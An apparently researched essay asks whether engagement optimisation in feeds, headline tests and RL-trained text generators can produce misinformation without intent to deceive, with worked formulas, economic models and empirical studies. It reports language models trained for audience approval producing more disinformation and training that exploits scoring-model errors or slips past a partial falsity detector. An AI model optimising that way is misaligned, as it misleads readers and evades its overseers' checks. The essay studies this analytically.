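# Can engagement optimisation produce misinformation without intent to deceive?

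## The question and the terms it depends on

Engagement is an audience's measured reaction to a piece of content, such as clicks, views, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement optimisation means choosing, ranking or generating content to increase those reactions. Social networks, publishers and advertisers use software to do this. The measures count reactions whether or not the content is accurate. The question is whether such software can produce misleading stories that look like news when nobody involved is trying to deceive anyone.

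In *What's New About Fake News?*, the philosophers Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019) address the question in one sentence and a footnote. They imagine a machine-learning program built only to win as many views as possible and so advertise some product. Its initial programming does not concern deception or the imitation of journalism, and its programmers never considered either as a way of winning views. The philosophers think such a program could very plausibly end up generating fake news. Their only suggestion as to how, in the footnote, is that the program might "search the available space of options" and settle on news-like content, meaning content that looks like a report of real events. They compare it to sentencing algorithms, which, they write, quickly made use of racial data although their designers had never considered this.

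Pepp and colleagues had already made the same point with an imagined tabloid, while arguing against definitions of fake news that require an intention to deceive. The tabloid's owners want profit and reward staff who increase it. Through trial and error, the staff find that obviously absurd stories sell best, so they all write them, perhaps honestly believing that no reader could take them seriously. Any of these people could stop and ask what readers will come away believing. The view-maximising program automates the search for what sells, and possibly nobody reads the stories before they are published.

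There is a gap between this case and misinformation. Pepp and colleagues define fake news by its origin (roughly, widely spread stories that people treat as journalism although no journalistic process produced them), so on their account a fake news story can be true. The program could produce fake news in that sense without misleading anyone about the events it reports. To get misinformation out of it, one has to add that misleading stories sometimes do better than accurate ones. Spelled out in steps, the argument then runs like this:

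1. An optimiser favours whatever raises its measure, among the options it can reach.
2. Misleading news-like content sometimes raises the measure more than accurate content does.
3. Such content is among the options the optimiser can reach.
4. Nobody between the objective and the reader need aim at a false belief.

Therefore misinformation can arise without intent to deceive.

The first three steps fit in a line of notation. Let $A$ be the set of items the optimiser can reach, sorted into accurate and misleading ones, and let $m(a)$ be the engagement that item $a$ earns. A perfect optimiser picks

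$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} m(a).$$

If $A$ contains a misleading item $x$ with $m(x) > m(a)$ for every accurate $a$ in $A$, then $a^*$ is misleading. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so accuracy affects the choice only if it affects engagement.

The second premise is fairly easy to satisfy because it includes the word "sometimes". The conclusion would still follow if accurate stories outperformed inaccurate ones in nine cases out of ten. The first premise describes a tendency, since real optimisers estimate $m$ from noisy data and make mistakes. Designers can also interfere with this tendency by including something besides engagement in $m$ or by removing items from $A$.

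The fourth premise is a claim about possibility, so finding a liar behind one story doesn't refute it. It depends on the distinction between intending readers to believe something false and merely foreseeing that they will, since a company might expect to mislead some readers and carry on for other reasons.

### Three forms of optimisation, and the people around them

Optimisers differ a good deal in what they can reach. A ranking system chooses among items that already exist. X (2026), in the notes to the published code of its "For You" feed, describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post. The actions include liking it, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The feed then scores the post by a weighted sum,

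$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

with positive weights on actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. None of the fifteen is a judgement about whether the post is true. A false post can still lose ground if users tend to report it or block its author, so truth gets in by way of users' reactions, to whatever extent users notice. Separate filters take out spam and gore regardless of score. X also writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", leaving the model to learn relevance from users' past behaviour. If the feed lifts one kind of post above another, then, no engineer need have written a rule to that effect.

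Testing starts from a handful of variants and lets the audience decide between them. Upworthy, an American media site founded in 2012, did this with headlines on a very large scale. Its editors proposed several headlines for one article, the site showed them to different visitors at random, and it counted the clicks. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on using language models in such experiments, puts the average test at 4.64 variants, each with about 3,569 showings and a click rate of 1.52%. Visitors saw the headline and sometimes a picture, but they did not see the article. The click therefore came before they had any chance to find out whether the article bore the headline out. (The records have a known flaw: Matias, Munger and colleagues, in a correction to the archive of these tests, warn that randomisation problems may have affected 7,004 of them, or 22%.)

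People are bad at guessing which headline will get more clicks, but programs can learn to predict it from click records. *LOLA* reports a survey in which respondents had to pick the catchier of two headlines whose click rates differed significantly, and they did not do significantly better than chance. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked a language model with eight billion parameters which of two Upworthy headlines readers would click, and it was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for chance. They then trained the same model on click records from earlier tests, and its accuracy on 2,892 later pairs was 86.5%. Those pairs all had a clear winner, which made the task easier. When the model had to pick the best headline from a full set, which averaged about four headlines, it was right 46.1% of the time. The model still learned to predict clicks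 usefully without anyone explaining to it why people click.

A model that scores text in this way can also be used to train another model that writes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta first took pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a scoring model to give a higher score to the wording that got more clicks. Meta then trained AdLlama with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with a higher score, or reward. The reward was the text's predicted appeal, minus penalties for length and for straying too far from the starting model. In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate of about 3.3%,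 compared with about 3.1% for those who had a model trained only to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7%.

Others besides Meta do this. *RELATE* (2026) presents an ad-writing system whose reward combines how often ads lead to purchases or similar actions with the quality and diversity of the text. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) optimises for the gain in click-through rate over human-written text for the same item.

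AdLlama is close to the program that Pepp and colleagues imagined, since it writes text to promote products and clicks shape its reward. There are also important differences, because it starts from the advertiser's own words, its output is ad copy, and no ad runs until the advertiser selects it. When Jiang and colleagues discuss what their reward leaves out, they mention creativity, the advertiser's instructions about tone and the diversity of ads on the platform, but not accuracy. The omission shows how a capable team can build such a system with its attention on other things, though it isn't evidence that the ads became less accurate. Pepp and colleagues suppose roughly the same of the programmers in their thought experiment.

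Each of these optimisers is part of a process that also involves people. A designer picks the measure to optimise, a company deploys the program, the program selects or writes content, a content creator supplies material, and someone may share the result. Any of the people involved could intend to deceive, and the form of optimisation affects where to look for that intent.

With a ranked feed, the obvious place to look for intent to deceive is the creator of the post. If the creator is lying, the feed spreads a deception that already existed, and the case does not support the fourth premise. It would support the premise if the creator were sincere. Pepp and colleagues think that even the originator of "Pizzagate", the false 2016 story that prominent Democrats ran a paedophile ring out of a pizza restaurant, may have believed it.

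In a headline test, an editor writes or approves every variant, including any misleading one, though the editor may not know which will win, as the survey suggests. With a trained generator, the program itself creates the text. This makes it the clearest case of misinformation without intent. It also has the widest range of options, which includes any text the model can write.

### One story, four headlines

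The second premise is about misleading content, and it is easy to mistake evidence about other things for evidence about that. Suppose the water company in the invented town of Eastmere tests 400 taps for lead. Two samples, both from a building that has been empty for years, are slightly above the legal limit. The company replaces the pipes there, and repeat tests are clean. There are four possible headlines for the story.

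| Headline | Kind | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Eastmere's taps fail lead test | False | The figure is two taps in 400 |
| Tests find lead above legal limit in Eastmere tap water | Misleading, though true in every word | Readers will conclude that the town's water is unsafe |
| Eastmere's poisoned-water catastrophe | Exaggerated | It inflates a small, real problem |
| Eastmere tested 400 taps for lead. Here's what the lab found | Clickbait | It holds back the result to get a click |

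A sentence is false if it doesn't match the facts, but whether it is misleading also depends on the audience. In *Fake News!*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) count content as misleading if it tends to make people's beliefs less accurate, at least for some audiences. An engineer at the water company would learn nothing false from the second headline, while a parent in Eastmere might start buying bottled water. Weatherall and O'Connor's own example is the statement that the respected medical journal *Lancet* published an article linking autism and vaccines. The journal did publish it, but the statement leaves out that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of follow-up studies failed to replicate its findings.

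Exaggeration gradually becomes falsehood as it gets more extreme. The word "catastrophe" is too vague for a fact-checker to refute outright, but when it exaggerates an event, it will probably give readers a wrong idea of the event's scale.

Clickbait differs from the other terms because it need not leave anyone with a false belief. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) argue in *Te Ahorré Un Click* that its defining feature is a curiosity gap, in which the headline gives part of the information and withholds the rest so that people will click. They distinguish this from sensationalism and from headlines that the article doesn't support. One headline in Jung and An's data that fits the description, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", had a click rate of 1.20%, against 0.27% for a rival that revealed the superhero was Batman. One pair is weak evidence, and the rival also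 ended in a question, which Jung and An find lowers clicks. But the more successful headline made readers curious without leaving them worse informed.

An optimiser that filled a site with headlines like the one about Batman would be annoying, but it would not have produced misinformation. Studies showing that clickbait or emotional language attracts clicks therefore support the second premise only if the clickbait or the emotion also misleads. It often does, since a single headline can be false, exaggerate and withhold key details at once, but this still has to be checked.

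Research on clickbait has also run into the problem of intent. Mordecki and colleagues propose a definition in which the headline "deliberately" omits information. But when they labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news sources, they dropped that condition because an annotator can't see what the writer intended. Instead, they asked what the text left out that the context did not make obvious. Three annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So people can classify clickbait, at least, without knowing the intent behind it, which is useful when the text may have no mind behind it.

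### What to call the program's output

Weatherall and O'Connor describe a common distinction between two kinds of misleading content. People make or share misinformation believing it is true, with no intention to mislead, whereas they make or share disinformation in order to mislead.

The view-maximising program fits neither definition well. Its programmers never thought about deception, so its output is not disinformation in this sense. But the definition of misinformation requires a sincere believer, and there may be none, because the programmers have no view about the stories and it's doubtful that a program tuned only to view counts believes them either. A person can also fit neither definition well. Weatherall and O'Connor mention someone who seeks to monetise engagement on a website "without concern for the other impacts of their content", and such a person need neither believe the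 content nor want anyone else to.

Researchers' usage doesn't settle what the terms mean. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) call false material in language models' posts "disinformation", although they argue that training for audience approval produces it inadvertently. Weatherall and O'Connor end up using "misinformation" as an umbrella term for misleading content of every kind. The argument needs this broad sense, covering false or misleading content whatever its source, because the conclusion that misinformation can arise without intent is then an empirical claim that could have turned out to be false. If "misinformation" meant only content that nobody intended to be misleading, the conclusion would be true by definition.

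### Whether it can happen, whether it does, and how often

People who discuss this topic tend to confuse three questions that call for different evidence. One sound example, even from a laboratory, is enough to show that engagement optimisation *can* produce misinformation without intent to deceive. Showing that it *does* requires a deployed optimiser, a misleading result, some reason to think the optimisation caused that result, and no one in the causal chain who intended to deceive. Showing how *often* it happens requires a rate and an estimate of what the rate would have been without the optimisation.

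Google Discover, the personalised feed in Google's smartphone app, shows how hard the middle question is. Google adopted AI-written headlines there as policy in January 2026, and some of them have been plainly wrong. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) cites "US reverses foreign drone ban", which appeared on an article reporting the opposite. 9to5Google found its own article, which advised readers not to expect faster speeds from a newer wireless charger, retitled "Qi2 slows older Pixels". The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reports that "Steam Machine price revealed" replaced a headline that gave no price. It also describes a subtler case, in which an article said that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a popular German retailer, and the AI headline was "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". That headline is arguably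 defensible, but a reader would take it for a much bigger claim.

This is misleading news-like text in a product that people use, and there is no sign that anyone at Google wanted readers to believe false things about drones. Google has said that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction", and according to CJR the company runs tens of thousands of live traffic experiments a year, but neither fact shows that engagement optimisation caused these errors. A program that summarises articles can reverse a headline's meaning without being optimised for engagement, and ordinary summarising error looks like the simpler explanation for the drone headline.

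A collection of bad headlines also can't show how common they are, since journalists picked them for being bad. El and Zou did measure rates, in posts by two language models that they trained on the preferences of simulated readers. An automated judge flagged 1.66% of one model's posts as disinformation before the training and 4.79% after. For the other model, the share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

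## How optimising for engagement selects content

Training for approval makes some texts more likely and others less likely, so it can have opposite effects on different models, as it did on El and Zou's two. How much more or less likely false texts become depends on how often the model wrote them before training, how well they score against the alternatives, and how strongly the training favours high-scoring texts. For reinforcement learning, a standard formula relates these quantities.

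### What training does to a text generator

Suppose a company has a language model that writes headlines, and it wants headlines that people click. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes headline $y$ for a given article, and let $r(y)$ be the reward, which here is the headline's click rate. Training searches for new probabilities $p(y)$ that earn a high average reward while staying close to the old ones. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the usual objective:

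$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the headlines that the new model writes. The second is a penalty for straying from the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favours headlines that the old one rarely wrote. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for having a penalty, as AdLlama's training did, is that the reward is often only another model's prediction. Without the penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a narrow set of outputs that score well because they exploit the scoring model's errors.

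The best possible solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, p_0(y) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\exp$ is the exponential function and $Z$ is the sum of $p_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over all headlines, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives this by rewriting the objective. With $\beta$ written out, the objective equals $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \ln Z$. The second part doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence in the first part is never negative, so training can do no better than to make $p$ equal to $p^*$. Practical training methods only approximate this objective, so the formula describes where training pulls a model, and a real model may stop short of it.

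In an invented example, an article has three possible headlines. The reward $r$ for each headline is its click rate in percentage points, so a click rate of 2.0% gives $r = 2.0$.

| Headline | Click rate | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.2, with 1 point off for falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, accurate | 1.0% | 90% | 79.1% | 32.3% | 68.5% |
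| Vivid, accurate | 1.3% | 9% | 14.4% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| Inflated, false | 2.0% | 1% | 6.5% | 53.2% | 0.8% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the plain headline gets a weight of $0.90 \times e^{2} \approx 6.65$, the vivid one $0.09 \times e^{2.6} \approx 1.21$, and the false one $0.01 \times e^{4} \approx 0.55$. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares in the table. The false headline gets twice as many clicks as the plain one, but it was so rare at the start that it makes up only about one headline in fifteen.

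The false headline overtakes the plain one once the penalty $\beta$ drops below roughly 0.22. Training multiplies the ratio of two headlines' shares by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. For the false headline against the plain one, that factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 148 at $\beta = 0.2$. An engineer could lower $\beta$ to 0.2 simply to get more clicks, and the average click rate would rise from 1.04% before training to 1.58%.

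In the last column, the company subtracts one point of reward from false headlines. The false headline then scores the same as the plain one and almost disappears. The average click rate drops to 1.10%. That is still higher than before training, but most of the gain is lost.

The calculation uses only a starting probability and a reward for each headline, plus the strength of the penalty. No term in it represents a belief, an aim or a plan. The word "false" is in the table for the reader's benefit, and deleting it would change only the last column. A company needs a way to tell that the headline is false only if it wants to *prevent* that headline.

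A model can come to write the false headline 53% of the time without having beliefs or aims, though a real language model might have something like them. The Bayesian language in this literature might suggest that beliefs are involved. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the optimal model as the original model updated to account for the reward, much as a person updates a belief on new evidence. But the probabilities being updated are how often the model writes each headline, not its confidence that the headline is true.

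The argument's third premise is that the generator can "reach" misleading content. Under the formula, this means that the content has a starting probability above zero, because a headline that starts at exactly zero stays there. A very low starting probability is much weaker protection. If the false headline had started at one in a million, with the plain headline taking up the difference, its share would be about 0.01% at $\beta = 0.2$ but about 93% at $\beta = 0.05$. A model that has learned from large amounts of human writing presumably gives some probability to inflated headlines, so such models easily satisfy the third premise, and the strength of the optimisation matters more.

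### Tests and ranked feeds

A headline test selects more crudely. If each of the three headlines were shown 3,569 times, the average in Upworthy's tests, they would get about 36, 46 and 71 clicks. The first two could easily swap places by chance, but neither would often beat the third. Once an editor has put the false headline on the list, it no longer matters how likely anyone was to think of it.

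Which posts a ranked feed promotes depends heavily on the weights in its score. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) examined the weights that X published in 2023, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Because the score is a sum, a post can make up for a reply probability that is one percentage point lower with a like probability that is 27 points higher. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts that people approve of quickly but don't have much to say about.

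Li and Gao rebuilt a version of the ranking system and calibrated it with posts about the 2024 American election, which they labelled by the credibility of the news sites the posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility posts. Li and Gao then simulated a different rule, which reduces a post's score if the system predicts too few replies and quotes. At its stricter settings, the rule cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%, with no loss of engagement in the simulation. Changing the weights was much less useful, and 74.3% of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried worsened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts.

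Low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many impressions on X as high-credibility ones, although the paper's title suggests that misinformation was beating accurate news. The advantage that Li and Gao identify for low-credibility posts is relative to what those posts would have received under another scoring rule. This is still relevant because a scoring rule can give unreliable posts more exposure than a feasible alternative would, even if reliable posts get more overall. The credibility labels apply to sources rather than individual posts, so some of the low-credibility posts may have been accurate.

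### How creators respond to the measure

The posts available to a ranked feed change over time, because people notice what does well and make more of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this response as a game between two or more content creators, with a platform and a user who arrives at random. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality, $q$, and into "gaming", $g$. Gaming covers tricks such as clickbait and sensational language, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the user. In one simple version of the model,

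$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g, \qquad \text{user's utility} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It lies between 0 and 1, so tricks are the easier way to gain engagement. The user's tolerance for tricks is $t$, and $\alpha$ is the utility of an item made with no effort.

The creators choose $q$ and $g$ at the same time, knowing what kinds of user exist but not which one will arrive. The platform sees the user's tolerance. It excludes any item the user would refuse because its utility to them is negative, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. The creator of the recommended item receives a payoff of 1, and every creator's payoff is reduced according to the effort they made.

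Immorlica and colleagues prove that there is always a Nash equilibrium in which every creator follows the same strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. The shared strategy generally involves randomising, because a rival could narrowly outdo any predictable choice.

A creator would prefer to use only tricks, but users won't accept an item that leaves them worse off than having nothing. The creator therefore adds the least quality that users will accept, which is $\max(0,\, g/t - \alpha)$. If $t$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, one unit of gaming requires no quality and three units require two units of quality. As a result, items with more gaming have at least as much quality at equilibrium. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance, provided that gaming takes some effort or money. With several kinds of user, the pattern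 holds among the items aimed at each kind but may fail across the whole platform.

They checked the prediction against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They measured gaming by the participants' ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two were positively but weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Non-political tweets in the chronological feed showed no significant correlation. This is rather weak support for the model. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality.

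The model also implies that users can do worse under engagement ranking than if the platform recommended acceptable items at random. For example, suppose gaming takes no effort and $\alpha$ is positive. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks until the user's utility drops to zero. Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators put in none and the user gets $\alpha$. The result also holds when gaming takes effort, as long as all users have the same tolerance. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users get zero under both systems. When there are two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where engagement ranking is worse than random recommendation and others where it is better.

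When all users have the same tolerance for tricks, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still use them to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

Gaming in this model isn't the same as falsehood, although Immorlica and colleagues do mention time-intensive fact-checking as an example of quality that takes effort to produce. The model also assumes that users can judge an item correctly before they consume it, which is plausible for an offensive post but fits misinformation badly. A reader fooled by a false report doesn't experience the falsehood as a drawback. A trick that users can't detect doesn't affect the utility they act on, so the creator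 needn't add any quality to make up for it. The model therefore probably understates the problem for falsehoods that users can't detect.

The creators in the game choose their tricks knowingly, but they can know that a headline is sensational without wanting readers to believe something false. Real creators could also arrive at similar content by copying whatever did well last week, like the tabloid staff Pepp and colleagues describe.

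### Economic models of platforms and misinformation

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) model misinformation directly in *A Model of Online Misinformation*. A user sees an article's political message and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true. The user can share the article, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means publicly calling it out. Users enjoy sharing true articles and having others reshare them, and they suffer when others call them out. They update their beliefs rationally and find an article more credible when it fits their existing views.

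With such users, less reliable articles spread less in this model, all else equal. An unreliable article can overcome this disadvantage if it is sensational, meaning that sharing it brings a larger social reward.

The platform decides whose posts reach whom, and it does so to maximise the number of users who share each article, whether or not the article is true. If an article stays among like-minded users, fewer people see it, but those who do are less likely to call it out, so users share it more freely. For a reliable article, the smaller audience matters more, so the platform gets the most shares by connecting everyone. Below a certain level of reliability, the freer sharing matters more, so the platform gets the most shares by splitting users into two groups, which keeps the article from its likely opponents. That level is higher when society is more polarised or the article is more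 divisive, so the platform isolates more articles.

The platform in this model doesn't aim to make anyone believe something false. It keeps opponents away from an article because their objections would reduce sharing. However, it knows how reliable each article is and takes this into account, so it doesn't spread unreliable articles unknowingly. A system that learned from experience which audiences reshare which articles might end up targeting similar audiences without any measure of reliability, but the model doesn't cover that case.

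*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a model in which misinformation doesn't require lies. People are trying to learn a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each news item gives an estimate, and the estimates scatter around the truth, with most close to it and a few far off. The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds $1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares.

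Users in this model prefer items that agree with them, and they click more on items near the top. They like or share only items close to their own view, and people with more extreme views do so more often. Raising $\eta$ therefore moves extreme items up the ranking, where other users are more likely to click them. Total engagement rises, and so does misinformation, which Germano and colleagues measure as the average distance between the truth and the items people click. They call this "crowding out the truth". One remedy they analyse is a tax on each like or share, which would give the platform a reason to choose a lower $\eta$.

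This is the clearest theoretical case of misinformation without intent, since every user is sincere, no item is fabricated and the platform only counts reactions. It depends heavily on the assumption that the truth lies near the middle of opinion, so that extreme items are the inaccurate ones. Where most people are wrong and a committed minority is right, promoting what the minority shares could bring readers closer to the truth.

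D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested a related feedback loop with hundreds of people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants clicked on news items in a ranked list and could highlight the ones they liked, and their choices changed the ranking for later participants. One version of the list rewarded highlights strongly and gave the left, centre and right their own rankings, while the other did neither. Participants consumed more extreme and more polarised news with the first version, so the feedback loop appears with real people, at least when the two features are combined. The researchers measured the political position of the news but not its accuracy, so their results do not show whether the loop also favours inaccurate news.

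### When optimisation does not favour misleading content

The same formula that raises a false headline's share from 1% to 53% can also lower it. If the false headline in the example had a click rate of 1.3% and the vivid accurate one had 2.0%, training at $\beta = 0.2$ would give the accurate one a share of about 93% and reduce the false one's to about 0.3%. Optimisation favours accuracy wherever the most engaging option is accurate. Whether this is usually the case for news is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between stories.

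Readers can also punish deception by leaving. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) models a publisher and its readers in a game that goes on indefinitely. If a reader gains $B$ from each true story and loses $C$ from each piece of misinformation, reading is worthwhile only when the share of true stories is above $C/(B+C)$. The threat to stop reading can keep a publisher above that share even when misinformation would earn it more engagement. If $C$ is three times $B$, more than three quarters of the stories have to be true, so nearly a quarter can still be misinformation. This mostly truthful outcome is also only one of several possible equilibria. The threat works only if readers find out that stories were false and the publisher values their return. A program that counts today's views for an advertiser may not take return visits into account.

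A platform can build that concern into its objective by measuring engagement over a longer period. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of companies' experience with experiments, reports that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. An optimiser that used only the three-week result would have rejected the change. The review also reports that when a change to a social network's ranking affects its number of daily users, even half of the long-term effect takes around a month to appear.

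It takes months to measure whether people keep coming back, so companies look for early signs that they will. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring them in depth were the best predictors of continued use, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading. These were correlations, so they don't prove that rewarding saves would keep people on the platform.

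Long-term measures should help most against content that people regret clicking on, such as clickbait, but it is less clear that they help against falsehood. The YouTube change concerned trashy videos, which were not necessarily false. Someone who enjoys a false story and never discovers the error has no reason to leave, and a false story that flatters readers' politics might even bring them back.

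The most direct remedy is to remove or penalise misleading options, as in the last column of the table, but this requires a way to recognise them. Suppose the company's detector catches nine out of ten of the false headlines that the original model writes and applies the one-point penalty to those, while the rest keep their full reward. After training at $\beta = 0.2$, about 11% of headlines are false, compared with 1% before training, and the detector misses nearly all of them. This happens because training increases whatever still scores well, and it requires no intent to evade the detector. A detector that only checks whether sentences are false would also miss true but misleading headlines, like the one about lead in Eastmere's tap water.

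Partial filtering can also backfire because users who know about it put more trust in whatever is left. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a doubtful right-wing article and a population split evenly between left and right. With no filtering, the platform shows the article only to the right-leaning half. If a regulator removes less than a quarter of misinformation, the platform still does this, and misinformation reaches fewer people. Once the regulator removes more than a quarter, users trust the remaining content enough for the platform to gain by showing the article to everyone. At a removal rate of 30%, the expected reach of misinformation is 70% of users, up from 50% with no filtering. Above the one-quarter threshold, filtering is better than doing nothing only if it removes more than half of misinformation.

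## Whether misleading news earns more engagement and reach

In the worked example, the false headline took over only because it had an invented click rate of 2.0%. The argument's second premise holds only if real audiences behave that way at least some of the time. Most of the evidence comes from social networks, where researchers can count reactions, and it covers both engagement and reach. Reach is the number of people who see a post, which also depends on the ranking system, the account's following and how the platform treats posts it considers unreliable.

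### Stories that fact-checkers have judged

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) was for years the standard reference on this subject. Vosoughi and colleagues followed about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations judged whether the stories were true, and agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. After controlling for many other factors, Vosoughi and colleagues found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Users also found the false stories more novel. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories equally, so the difference seems to come from people.

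These data are old, and Twitter has since become X, with a new owner and ranking system. Fact-checkers also choose claims that look important or doubtful, so the true stories in the sample are not typical of accurate news, as *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) points out. The 70% figure therefore compares false rumours with true stories that were controversial enough to check, rather than with routine news such as a report of a council meeting.

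The original study also reported that falsehoods travelled "deeper", through longer chains of retweets. But stories with more retweets usually have longer chains anyway, so when Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, they compared true and false stories that had spread to the same number of people. Most of the difference in the shape of the spread disappeared. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes their conclusion that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ primarily in "basic infectiousness".

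A small difference in infectiousness can matter a lot. Suppose each share of a story leads on average to $R$ further shares, with $R$ below 1. The expected total is then

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

A story with $R = 0.90$ gets 10 shares on average and one with $R = 0.95$ gets 20, so being about 6% more shareable doubles a story's spread. The same advantage makes almost no difference to a typical post, which hardly anyone shares. The reanalysis therefore undermines the idea that false stories spread in a different way from true ones, but not the finding that people shared the false ones more readily, which the second premise needs.

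### Posts from unreliable sources

More recent studies mostly rate news sources rather than individual stories, which lets researchers cover every link, not just those fact-checkers picked. Mosleh and colleagues collected nearly 11 million posts, most of them from January 2024, that linked to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They scored each site from 0 to 1 using pooled ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, so differences in engagement can't be explained by people who share poor sources having more followers or writing catchier posts.

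A user's links to the lowest-quality sites drew roughly 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links drew more engagement on all seven platforms, including the left-leaning ones. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so a ranking algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues think users may prefer content from low-quality sites, perhaps because it is more novel, negative or moralising.

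The 7% gap, however, came more from the weak performance of some famous outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from the strong performance of unreliable ones, so it doesn't quite show that falsehood is attractive. Links to the *Times* may do badly because followers have already seen the news elsewhere. Paywalls don't explain the gap, since the result held after controlling for them. High-quality links were also far more common and earned far more engagement in total.

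A consortium under the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback has measured a much larger gap, but between accounts. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The consortium combined a list of the most-viewed accounts on each platform with a list of accounts that fact-checkers already knew. An account from the first list counted as low-credibility if it shared at least two false or misleading posts in the period, and as high-credibility if it shared credible news almost exclusively. Many accounts, such as those that mainly post opinions, were neither. The table gives average interactions (likes, comments and shares) per post for every 1,000 followers. The last column is the low-credibility average divided by the high-credibility average.

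| Platform | High-credibility | Low-credibility | Neither | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.70 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27.0 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

Science Feedback calls this ratio the "misinformation premium". Science Feedback's text gives ratios of about 9 for Facebook and 4 for Instagram, which are higher than its averages imply. The LinkedIn difference is not statistically significant. The premium already existed in the spring of 2025, when Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) put it at about 8 on YouTube, 7 on Facebook, 5 on Instagram and X, and 2 on TikTok.

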